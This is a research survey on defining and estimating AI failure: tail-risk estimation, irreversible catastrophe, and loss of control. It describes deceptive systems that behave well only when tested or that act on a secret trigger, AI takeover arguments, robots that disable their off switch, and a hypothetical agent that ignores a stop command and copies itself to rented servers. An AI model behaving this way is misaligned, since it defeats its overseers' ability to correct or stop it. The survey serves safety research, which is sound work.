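Model A looks more dangerous by worst-query risk and behaviour frequency, but Model B is more likely to cause a catastrophe over the whole set of queries. Lowering the threshold for behaviour frequency from 50% to 0.1% would also make Model B look more dangerous by that measure, at 100% compared with an unchanged 0.1% for Model A. Aggregate risk is the measure that matches a definition of failure in which one dangerous answer is too many.

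The remedies also differ. Model A's developers could find the bad query and train the model to refuse it. Model B's developers would need to make the model safer in general, filter its answers or allow fewer uses, because there is no bad query to find.

Jones and colleagues used the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast risk for a larger number of queries. They converted each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and plotted the scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that scored at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the top of this plot should be close to a straight line for many distributions, so they fitted a line and extended it.

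Each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the highest elicitation probability, the chance that the most dangerous query produces a dangerous answer, by the same proportion. Suppose this probability is typically 10⁻⁸ for 100 queries and 10⁻⁶ for 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. Shrinking it by a quarter again gives 10⁻⁴·⁵ for 10,000 queries, and once more gives about 10⁻³·⁴ for 100,000. Someone who repeated the most dangerous of those 100,000 queries would get a dangerous answer about once in 2,400 attempts, although no query in the original test came close to that rate.

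Most of the experiments used queries about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, are now several generations old. To save computing, the researchers mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence. Their forecasts of the risk from the worst query came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting the result for 90,000 queries from 900. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very wrong. A simpler method had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk much more often.

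With 1,000 test queries, estimates of aggregate risk were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. Estimates this accurate are useful for deciding which behaviours need attention first, but much less useful for deciding whether to release a system, since a factor of 20 could separate a 1% chance of disaster from a 20% chance.

The researchers never forecast more than about a thousandfold beyond their test data, because checking a longer forecast would have required millions or billions of queries. They also assumed that later queries came from the same source as the test queries, which would not be true of attackers who learn from their failures. They suggest also using the method during deployment, as a form of detection. Developers could track the highest elicitation probability so far and stop or repair a system before a dangerous answer became likely.

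*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare events without access to a model's internals. The method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose one prompt in ten gets an answer of more than 1,000 words, one in ten of those prompts gets more than 3,000, and one in ten of those gets more than 10,000. An answer of more than 10,000 words then has a probability of 1 in 1,000, but the researchers only have to estimate one-in-ten probabilities. At each step, they create new prompts by slightly changing those that passed the previous threshold. As few as 200 runs were enough to estimate the probability of extremely long answers. The researchers applied the method to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models.

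Length can increase gradually, but a model might show no partial signs before it helps with an attack. Eshra and colleagues also generated their prompts by using another model to map random numbers to words. They warn that the resulting probabilities allow controlled comparisons but do not estimate how often a behaviour will occur in real use.

### Estimating tail risk without a failing input

The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate a model's risk of catastrophe even if nobody can find an input that causes one. Its example is an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest building something like a doomsday device. A second system, the catastrophe detector, checks each suggestion. The goal is to calculate how likely the assistant is to trigger the detector on a given mix of inputs, even if billions of sampled inputs would never trigger it.

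The main reason to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure is the possibility of deception. An AI system with harmful aims might behave well whenever it suspected a test, so adversarial training would find nothing to correct. But such a system would probably fail to recognize a test occasionally. Its chance of doing something catastrophic in a test might be tiny and still much higher than that of a harmless system, which would be very unlikely to cause a complicated catastrophe by accident. Even a rough estimate of this chance could distinguish the two.

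The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how knowledge of a model's structure could help estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions are all true, and each is true one time in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it directly would take around 10¹⁸ samples, while estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about 3 million in total.

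The estimate assumes that the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Estimates of the risk that layered safeguards all fail could also be too low, because the safeguards' mistakes may overlap.

Real networks have no list of conditions, so the researchers need a general method. One approach describes the range of activity in a network's first layer as a bell curve in many dimensions. It then calculates the bell curve that best fits the second layer, and continues layer by layer to the detector's output, without running any actual input through the network.

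The Alignment Research Center considers this version fundamentally flawed and gives the example of a network that performs a complicated yes-or-no calculation on its input, repeats the calculation, and outputs 1 if the answers match. The network always outputs 1. A method that handles one layer at a time discards the information about how the first answer was calculated, so it treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates that they match half the time. A better method would have to detect that both layers do the same calculation.

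An early paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), compared ways of estimating how often small language models would produce a particular rare word. Methods that modelled the models' internal activity beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling, which looks for inputs that produce the word, did better than both. According to a summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, the team then turned to simpler networks with random weights.

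Its work now centres on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Roughly, the conjecture is that a method that reasons from a network's structure can estimate the network's average output at least as well as random sampling can in the same computing time, given a suitable explanation of that structure. The explanation could be as large as the network and make no sense to a person.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026) supports the conjecture in a simple case, that of untrained multilayer perceptrons (a basic type of neural network). On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best methods sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also reports estimates of rare events. Using about as much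 arithmetic as *N* samples, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/*N* to within 30% of the true value. Sampling is almost useless for probabilities that small.

The rare-event result matters because an estimate's error has to be small compared with the probability itself, and a method can beat sampling on average error without meeting that standard. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that always guessing zero is extremely accurate in absolute terms when an event is very rare. If the true probability is one in a million, a guess of zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹², while an estimate from 1,000 samples has an average squared error of about 10⁻⁹. The guess of zero has about a thousandth of the error, but it gives a developer no information about the risk.

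The method does not yet work on trained networks, which contain patterns that random networks lack. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* says that even matching sampling on one trained model with 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough, and current language models have billions of parameters or more. In the center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher describes a plan to watch a model throughout its training, record each new structure as it forms, and use the record to improve the estimate. The researcher says that the team does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of this step, and that continued failure to find one would be a "huge red flag". The team has also spent very little time on realistic inputs. For now, the proposal gives a reason to fund research but does not show that any particular system is safe.

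### The assumptions behind the estimates

| Method | What it can estimate | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Clean tests and the rule of three | An upper limit on the failure rate | Tests are independent, match real use and reveal every failure |
| Adversarial search, as in Ziegler and colleagues | How hard it is to find a failure | Later attackers have similar skills and look in similar places |
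| Importance sampling, as in Kim and colleagues or Angell and colleagues | The probability of a rare failure on stated inputs | The altered tests can reach every important failure, and researchers can calculate the correction |
| Extrapolation, as in Jones and colleagues | Risk over many more queries | Later queries come from the same source, and the trend continues |
| A chain of thresholds, as in Eshra and colleagues | The probability of extreme behaviour on constructed prompts | The behaviour has degrees that a program can measure |
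| Reasoning from internals, as at the Alignment Research Center | The probability of catastrophe on a described mix of inputs | Researchers capture the structure that matters and can specify the detector and the inputs |

All of these methods also need someone or something to recognise a catastrophe. Recognition errors that hardly matter when failures are common can badly distort an estimate of rare ones. Suppose one answer in a million is catastrophic and an automatic judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. Among a million answers, the judge would flag about 100 harmless ones and at most one real catastrophe. People could recheck the flagged answers by hand, but this would not reveal a catastrophe that the judge had missed.

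The Alignment Research Center suggests building the detector from a weaker, trusted AI system and giving it more time, the chance to question the stronger system, and permission to flag anything it does not understand. This may still fail if the stronger system knows of dangerous actions that the weaker one cannot recognise. In that case, even a perfect calculation would give the wrong answer, because it measures how often the detector objects, not how often a catastrophe occurs.

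An estimate of the risk of catastrophe can also be wrong because of the inputs it is based on. A deceptive system might cause harm only when it receives a signal that its developers cannot produce, such as the solution to an unsolved cryptographic puzzle. Tests and estimates that rely on inputs the developers can generate would miss this behavior. The Alignment Research Center hopes eventually to use whatever information the system has about its future inputs. Until someone can do that, developers can guard against such a system without guessing the signal by limiting what it can do on any input, for example by denying it access to laboratory equipment or weapons.

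## Failure as a state with no way back

Some writers define failure by what is still possible afterward, so that a system or a whole civilisation has failed once it can no longer recover. A disaster that kills many people may not count as failure in this sense if the survivors can rebuild, and a society could lose the ability to recover without any disaster. The idea comes mostly from philosophers who study the largest risks to humanity, though researchers have also turned it into a formula for training robots.

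### Failures that end the learning

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. An "endurable" risk may cause great destruction, but people can recover from it or find ways to cope. A "terminal" risk kills its victims or cripples them for good. An existential risk is both global and terminal, so it would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be endurable on this scale, though Bostrom stresses that endurable does not mean acceptable.

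In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) similarly defines existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He describes three ways to lose it: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. A permanent dystopia might begin without any deaths, so someone counting catastrophic events could miss it. A plague that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe by almost any measure, but it would not be existential if civilisation recovered.

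People usually make dangerous technology safer by learning from accidents. After a plane crash, for example, investigators find the cause and engineers change the design. Both philosophers put prevention first because an existential catastrophe leaves no later chance to apply its lessons. Bostrom therefore calls it "unworkable" to wait and see what happens, limit the damage and learn from it. Recovery measures are by definition useless after an existential catastrophe, but they can stop a smaller disaster from becoming one.

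Ord adds that humanity must avoid such a catastrophe across its entire future. A small constant risk per century adds up, just as a small risk per use does, so the risk has to keep falling, and lowering it once is not enough.

People can still learn from near misses. In 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine off Cuba wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and the political officer agreed. Their agreement would have been enough on the other three submarines in the group, but this one also carried the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, whose consent was needed too, and he refused. The episode shows the value of requiring one more person's consent.

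A practical weakness of the definition is that nobody can observe that a state is unrecoverable, only that nobody has recovered from it yet. The claim that there is no way back is a prediction about everything later generations might try, so authors have to argue for it, and readers should check whether they do.

### The argument that there is no second attempt

The best-known current version of the argument is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

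The argument starts from the possibility that an AI system with unwanted goals behaves well for as long as people can correct it. Laboratory tests would then show only how it behaves when it cannot win. *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a LessWrong post, states that the first real test of the developers' theories comes when the system first has a real opportunity to betray people, in conditions that differ fundamentally from any laboratory. Theories about complicated systems often fail on their first try in such conditions. Engineers can normally fix the fault and try again, but here a failure would leave nobody to do so.

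If failure is a state with no way back, mitigation has to rely almost entirely on prevention. Better testing helps little if the decisive test is the real event, and recovery plans only work if people survive. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to stop the development of more powerful AI by international agreement.

A review in Lawfare argues that the conclusion depends on three questions the book does not settle: how hard it is to align an AI system, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

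If an AI system tried to seize power and people stopped it, they would have a second chance and would learn a great deal, much as they do from a plane crash. The argument therefore holds only if the first serious attempt is likely to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a capable system would wait until success was likely. This is plausible for a single patient system but less so for many different systems, some of them reckless.

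How much people can learn from weaker systems before an irreversible failure depends on how much time they have. In a 2021 interview with the AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan, Paul Christiano guessed that one to five years would pass between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance that this gap would last only about a month. If researchers need three months to find a serious fault, understand it and retrain, one to five years allows 4 to 20 corrections, and a month allows none. Extra time helps only if lessons from weaker systems still apply to stronger ones, which is the point Yudkowsky and Soares doubt most.

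Critics also complain that nothing could count against the argument. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists several critiques of the book, including "Unfalsifiable stories of doom" by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. If a safe system and a deceptive one would both behave well in the laboratory, then good behaviour is weak evidence either way. But parts of the argument are testable. For example, researchers have found that some current models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

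The argument is strong as a conditional. If the first real opportunity is sudden, very different from earlier tests and likely to end in success for the AI system, developers should not create it. The book's near-certainty is justified only if all three conditions hold, and the evidence for them is much weaker than the logic that connects them.

### A penalty for closing off options

Reinforcement learning researchers have tried to make a program avoid irreversible changes on a much smaller scale. Their motive was the side effects problem from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", in which a robot knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to. Listing everything a robot should leave alone is hopeless, so Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a general penalty for making other states of the world harder to reach:

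*d*(*x*; *b*) = (1/*N*) × the sum over all states *y* of max( *R*(*b*; *y*) − *R*(*x*; *y*), 0 )

- *x* is the current state of the world, and *b* is a baseline for comparison, such as the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing.
- *N* is the number of possible states.
- *R*(*x*; *y*) is how easily the robot can get from *x* to *y*. In the simplest version it is 1 if the robot can get there at all and 0 if it cannot.

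The robot's total reward at each step is its task reward minus β × *d*, where β sets how much side effects matter.

Suppose a robot stands on square 1 of a corridor four squares long and one square wide, with a box on square 2. It can push the box but cannot pull it or climb over it. If each combination of their positions counts as a state, the robot can reach six states: one with the box on square 2, two with it on square 3, and three with it on square 4.

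| | Start | After one push | After two pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the robot can still reach | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Relative reachability penalty | 0 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| Penalty for being unable to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows an older, simpler penalty that reaches its maximum after one push. If the robot's task requires that push, the penalty does not discourage a second. It would also treat breaking one vase and breaking a hundred as equally bad. With relative reachability, the second push triples the penalty, which gives the robot a reason to stop after the first.

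Krakovna and colleagues tested the relative reachability penalty in small grid worlds, including one from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In that grid, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, but a slightly longer path leaves it movable. Robots with the relative reachability penalty took the longer path, while those with the older penalty pushed the box into the corner.

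The choice of baseline mattered just as much. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the robot tries to prevent all irreversible change, including change it didn't cause. In a grid with a sushi restaurant, the robot took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot done nothing from the start, it may undo its own work. A robot rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compared each state with what would have happened if the robot had skipped only its latest action. This avoided both problems in their grids.

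If a side-effect penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that step, it can leave a robot with no reason to prevent damage it has set in motion. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. A robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. The robot incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase would break even if the robot did nothing, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door. The paper proposes rewarding the robot for keeping possible future tasks achievable, and returns to the baseline of doing nothing from the start.

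That choice brings back the risk that the robot undoes its own work. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, concluded that no existing baseline prevents the harmful kind of undoing while allowing the useful kind. They also pointed out that doing nothing is sometimes dangerous, for example when a system is driving a car on a motorway. And if even small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, a strong penalty may stop the robot from acting at all.

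The exact penalty is also impossible to calculate outside a toy world, because the method compares every state with every other. Some versions of the penalty led the robot to disable its own off switch, since being switched off would have reduced what it could reach. This points to a deeper fault in *R*, which measures what the robot can reach but not what people can. If only the robot could put a room back in order, the penalty would treat the room as recoverable even though its owners could not restore it themselves.

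### Undo buttons for software agents

Work on AI agents that use software tools shares this concern, mostly without the formula. Researchers now tend to classify individual actions by whether someone can undo them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which a developer can always roll back, from its changes to the world, which a developer can only partly roll back. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out the recovery steps before anyone approves an action, so that a person can inspect them first.

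In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) cite relative reachability as a precedent for their five classes of reversibility. They count an action as exactly reversible only if someone fully recorded the earlier state, the user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Sending a message to outsiders is therefore irreversible even if the sender can delete it. They put 115 of 536 common tools in the least reversible class.

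Their experiments show how easily an undo can fail. Restoring the saved copy of a file returned it to its exact earlier state but also erased work that a colleague had added since. People may also disagree about what counts as reversible. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI system's help, the new rating matched the old one in only 75 cases. Because Sufi was the only reviewer and had also helped write the paper, this result is more a sign of unclear rules than a measure of accuracy.

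Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model to classify about a million agent actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, most users could manage an approval step for each irreversible action. But Anthropic had to examine the actions one at a time and could not see how they combined, and a long series of individually reversible actions can still produce an irreversible result.

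### Losing the way back gradually

In 2002, Bostrom used the term "whimper" for the slow version of this failure, in which a civilisation changes gradually but irrevocably until the things people value have almost disappeared. Three later works explain how AI might cause something similar.

Christiano's essay "What failure looks like" (2019) distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Machine learning could make institutions much better at reducing reported crime or raising profits than at keeping people safe or well informed. As more decisions depend on machine learning systems, people understand less of what is going on, and the systems resist attempts to change course. The essay also describes a faster failure, in which AI systems that seek influence have spread so widely that a shock causes many of them to fail at once.

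In the interview with Filan, Christiano compares people in the slow scenario to a very rich person whose instructions somehow never lead to anything, and who can't find out whom to hold responsible. He says people might be unable to take the work back from AI systems because they may have no other way of doing it that is nearly as efficient, and because those systems may by then control the means people would have used to hand it to someone else.

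"Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that an irreversible failure could happen even if no AI system seeks power. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need human workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill those roles, that incentive weakens. Losses of human influence may also reinforce one another, for instance if companies that need few workers lobby a government that no longer depends on income tax.

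The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" existential risks, which arrive in one overwhelming event, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption, wear down a society's resilience. Eventually a shock that the society would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Preventing that one shock would leave the society just as fragile when the next one came.

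These explanations lead to different remedies. Christiano thinks people will get through the transition safely only if AI systems look out for human interests, so his priority is alignment, including for goals that are hard to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much influence people still have, limiting AI's influence through regulation and taxes, and strengthening democratic institutions. They also want research on aligning whole societies as well as single AI systems. Kasirzadeh wants researchers and regulators to monitor how harms interact, which would connect work on present-day harms with work on existential risk.

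When a paper defines failure as a state with no way back, its mitigations cannot rely on testing a model's outputs one by one. Suppose a benefits office employs 1,000 officials, who decide 2% of claims wrongly. Over five years, the office hands all claims to an AI system that gets only 1% wrong, and lets the officials go. Every test shows an improvement. But the office needs 300 trained officials to handle urgent claims if the system fails or has to be switched off. At some point it drops below that number, and a year or two later most of the former officials have forgotten the rules or found other jobs. No test of outputs could have revealed the problem, because such tests don't measure how many trained officials remain. A manager could have found it by counting staff, or by switching the system off for a day each year.

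One objection is that slow changes give people time to respond. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point to smoking and to pedestrian deaths in the United Kingdom, both of which rose and then fell as people adapted. They also note that effective action on smoking came decades after people widely understood the harm. The objection therefore holds only if people notice that they need to respond before they lose the ability to do so. With smoking, that delay still left time to act, because smoking never deprived voters or governments of the power to restrict it.

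Another objection is that people with trustworthy AI advisers could ask them whether they were losing control. This would help with the confusion Christiano describes, but less with competition. A company that learned it was depending too much on AI might carry on anyway if it expected its rivals to do the same. A binding agreement could solve this, provided people still had enough influence to make one.

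Sceptics can also fairly ask what would show that the slide had begun, since almost any growth in the use of AI is consistent with it. Proponents need to name signs in advance, such as a set number of essential services that nobody could run by hand. They also have to show that a bad trend would become permanent. Bernardi and colleagues suggest this could happen, for example, if rapid job losses led to unrest and instability that were harder to address than the job losses would have been.

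### Making more states recoverable

If failure means a state with no way back, people can avoid it by creating ways back. By this definition, a state is no longer a failure once recovery becomes possible, even if it is extremely difficult.

Bernardi and colleagues describe how harm from AI develops in five steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and the harm has a wider impact. Most work on advanced AI deals with the first two steps, by changing what models can do or who may use them. Bernardi and colleagues want more work on the other three, which they call adaptation:

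- Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive.
- Defence makes it less likely that the use leads to the initial harm.
- Remedy reduces the impact once the initial harm has happened.

One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, steals secret designs and sells them to a foreign government. To avoid this, the company could make its employees' names and contact details harder to find. To defend against it, the company could train staff to spot such emails, and allow only a few people to open the designs, each with a colleague's approval. As a remedy, it could have stored false designs among the real ones, so that the buyer would not know which to trust. The company's own government could also give staff reasons not to work for the buyer, who may need the staff's unwritten knowledge to use the designs.

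If criminals made 1,000 attempts with no mitigations in place, and a tenth succeeded at a cost of $1 million each, the total cost would be $100 million. If avoidance halved the number of attempts, defence halved the success rate and remedies halved the damage from each success, the total would fall to $12.5 million. No single measure has to work very well, provided that each works independently of the others.

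Some remedies, such as rerunning an election, restore an earlier state. Bernardi and colleagues note that Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all done this. The remedy for the stolen designs is weaker, since nobody can make the buyer forget them. For a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, Bernardi and colleagues suggest that government agencies could remove harmful ones from important positions, much as agencies act against companies that break competition law. This works only while the agencies still have the power and knowledge to do it.

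Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation mainly because restrictions get harder to maintain as AI gets cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more to train in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. People disagree about the extent to which better adaptation would justify looser restrictions, but Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restrictions.

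It is hard to tell whether a country has adapted enough. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose measuring a country's vulnerability, its capacity to cope with a shock and its capacity to adapt over the longer term, using indicators such as medical stockpiles and the number of cybersecurity professionals. They tried this on Australia and found some areas to improve, including stockpiles and supply chains for health emergencies. But they could not say whether Australia was resilient enough, because they had no standard to compare it with. No one has shown that such indicators predict how well a country would recover from a shock caused by AI, either.

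### Releasing a model's weights

Some decisions are themselves irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Once a developer publishes them, people around the world copy them, and the developer cannot collect the copies. Users can also easily remove many of the safeguards. The Singapore research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) therefore treats the spread of a model's risks as irreversible from the moment of release.

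A developer who waits can still publish later, but publication cannot be undone. This favours waiting when the risks are uncertain and new information is likely to arrive soon. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer gradually gives more people access and watches what happens. Limiting access is not fully reliable, however, since Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began sharing it with selected researchers.

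Waiting to publish a model's weights also has drawbacks. Published weights let outsiders study the model and build on it, and they spread power over AI more widely. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open models are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones, so withholding a model may delay the spread of its capabilities by less than a year. That delay is valuable if people use it, for example to repair the software flaws that the model can find.

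The corridor example suggests that developers should ask how many good futures a release would rule out compared with not releasing, and how many it would open up. A rule against every irreversible step would forbid publishing a harmless translation model just as strictly as one that could help design a virus, in the same way that the older penalty treated one push the same as two. To help developers judge a release, Bengio and colleagues want them to test the worst case beforehand by retraining the model to do harm. They consider filters on the training data the hardest safeguard for users to remove after release.

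## Failure as loss of control

Some writers say a system has failed once people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. By this definition, publishing a model's weights would count as a failure even if no copy ever does any harm, because the developer can no longer switch off every copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes deliberate releases among the ways people could lose control, if the released system can act largely by itself.

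*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) found that writers usually treat loss of control as a hazard, meaning a state that may lead to harm, but that some treat it as a harm in itself. The choice affects what counts as a mitigation. A company with good backups may have dealt with most of the problem if loss of control is only a hazard, but if it is a harm, backups don't help and the company has to regain control.

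### Five definitions

Several official and policy documents now define loss of control, and they set the bar at very different heights:

- The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), as Barrett and colleagues quote it, refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate, lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which is enough. They include acting contrary to instructions, operating beyond the intended scope, and subverting a shutdown mechanism.
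- Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the research organisation RAND, require that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose system, and that the consequences are unintended and could be catastrophic.
- The first International AI Safety Report, from January 2025, requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control".
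- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

The definitions of loss of control in the two International AI Safety Reports differ by only a few words. The 2025 wording left it unclear whether people had lost control if they could regain it with great difficulty and at great cost, as Apollo Research's "Loss of Control Playbook" (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) pointed out. The 2026 wording counts this case as loss of control. The Singapore agenda, published six months after the 2026 report, still uses the older phrase.

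The documents also differ on what can cause a loss of control. The Singapore agenda includes people passively giving up control, as in gradual disempowerment, as well as AI systems actively undermining it. The 2026 report's chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind and leaves over-reliance on AI mostly to a chapter on human autonomy.

Stix and colleagues looked at how other safety-critical fields use the term "loss of control" and found no shared meaning that would carry over to AI. In aviation, it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path. In the nuclear industry, it can refer to a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source. One reason these meanings don't carry over is that an aircraft does not try to escape control, as an AI system might.

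### One ignored stop command

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to remove duplicate entries from its order records, and the agent starts deleting genuine orders. An engineer sends a stop command, but the agent ignores it and keeps deleting 100 orders a minute for ten minutes, until the engineer revokes its database access. Restoring the orders from a backup costs $20,000.

In a worse version, the agent has also copied itself to thousands of rented servers, and people can stop it only by shutting down much of the world's cloud computing for two weeks.

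| Definition | The agent stops after ten minutes | Stopping it takes a two-week shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| EU Code | Loss of control if read literally, but probably not in context | Loss of control |
| Somani and colleagues | Not a loss of control, because the consequences could not have been catastrophic | Loss of control |
| 2025 International AI Safety Report | Not a loss of control, because revoking access was a clear path | Unclear, because people have a path but a terrible one |
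| 2026 International AI Safety Report | Not a loss of control, because regaining control was cheap | Loss of control |

Stix and colleagues argue that the EU Code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. A shop's missing orders would not meet those conditions, so the ten-minute event would not qualify. It would qualify under the Code's definition alone, because for those ten minutes nobody could reliably shut the agent down.

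Under the bill's definition, losses of control are common enough to measure. If a company's agents receive 100,000 stop commands a year and ignore one in every thousand, the company has 100 losses of control to study. It can look for a pattern, change its software and check whether the number falls. A drop from 100 to 50 would be too large to attribute to chance. Under the 2026 definition, the company had no losses of control before or after the change, so it can't tell from its record whether the change helped.

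A broad definition favours monitoring and reporting, but it can fill the reports with trivial incidents. The bill includes any deviation from rules set by a system's designers, so a chatbot that uses a word its developer told it to avoid would technically meet the definition. Stix and colleagues worry that definitions like this encourage false alarms, which will lead officials to see loss of control as trivial or imaginary.

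A strict definition, by contrast, makes loss of control rare and final, so it favours prevention for the same reasons as a definition based on unrecoverable states. The evidence then has to come from warning signs and argument. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, considered estimating the risk numerically, as analysts do for cyberattacks, but gave up the idea. No catastrophic loss of control has ever happened, so there is no historical rate to use, and researchers have no agreed way to break such an event into steps and estimate the chance of each.

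A company that uses only the strict definition could also ignore 100 disobeyed stop commands because none of them counted as a loss of control. A scale of severity is one way to avoid this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes warning levels that rise from isolated incidents in real use (level 2), through consistent patterns across several deployments (level 3), to a breakdown of the control mechanisms (level 5). The shop's ten minutes would probably be at level 2. Such a scale lets people count small events without treating each one as a disaster, but it helps only if small events tend to come before large ones.

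### Deciding when it is an emergency

The 2026 wording covers cases more serious than a nuisance but short of a permanent loss of human control. In these cases people could regain control, but only with great difficulty, so it makes sense to plan for recovery. The 2026 report concludes that managing the risk could require substantial preparation, even though experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

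Somani and colleagues studied how ready governments and companies are for a loss of control. They found that companies' published safety frameworks differ on how to escalate a problem, and that no clear threshold exists for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly, and that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents. They put detection first because containment may not work if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

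The 2026 definition is a poor trigger for such a response. Ten minutes in, the engineer at the shop knows that the agent has ignored a command, but not whether regaining control will cost $20,000 or $20 billion. That becomes clear only after the cheap options have failed. Emergency planners therefore need a second rule based on what people can observe during the event. For example, a company might have to call for outside help if an agent ignores a stop command and its operator then fails to revoke its access. Such a rule would produce false alarms, and regular exercises would show whether people could cope with them.

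Some governments and researchers have started preparing for AI crises. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises simulate a meeting of the US government's most senior security officials during such a crisis. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) In February 2025, China published a national emergency plan that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) suggests that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, which would make resilience a core part of a country's AI strategy. This focus on resilience fits a definition of failure under which people can lose control many times.

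### Apollo's playbook

Stix and colleagues tried to find out what researchers mean by loss of control. They searched 130 works for scenarios that met at least one of four definitions, from the EU Code, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the 2025 International AI Safety Report and an earlier edition of the Singapore agenda. They found 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage.

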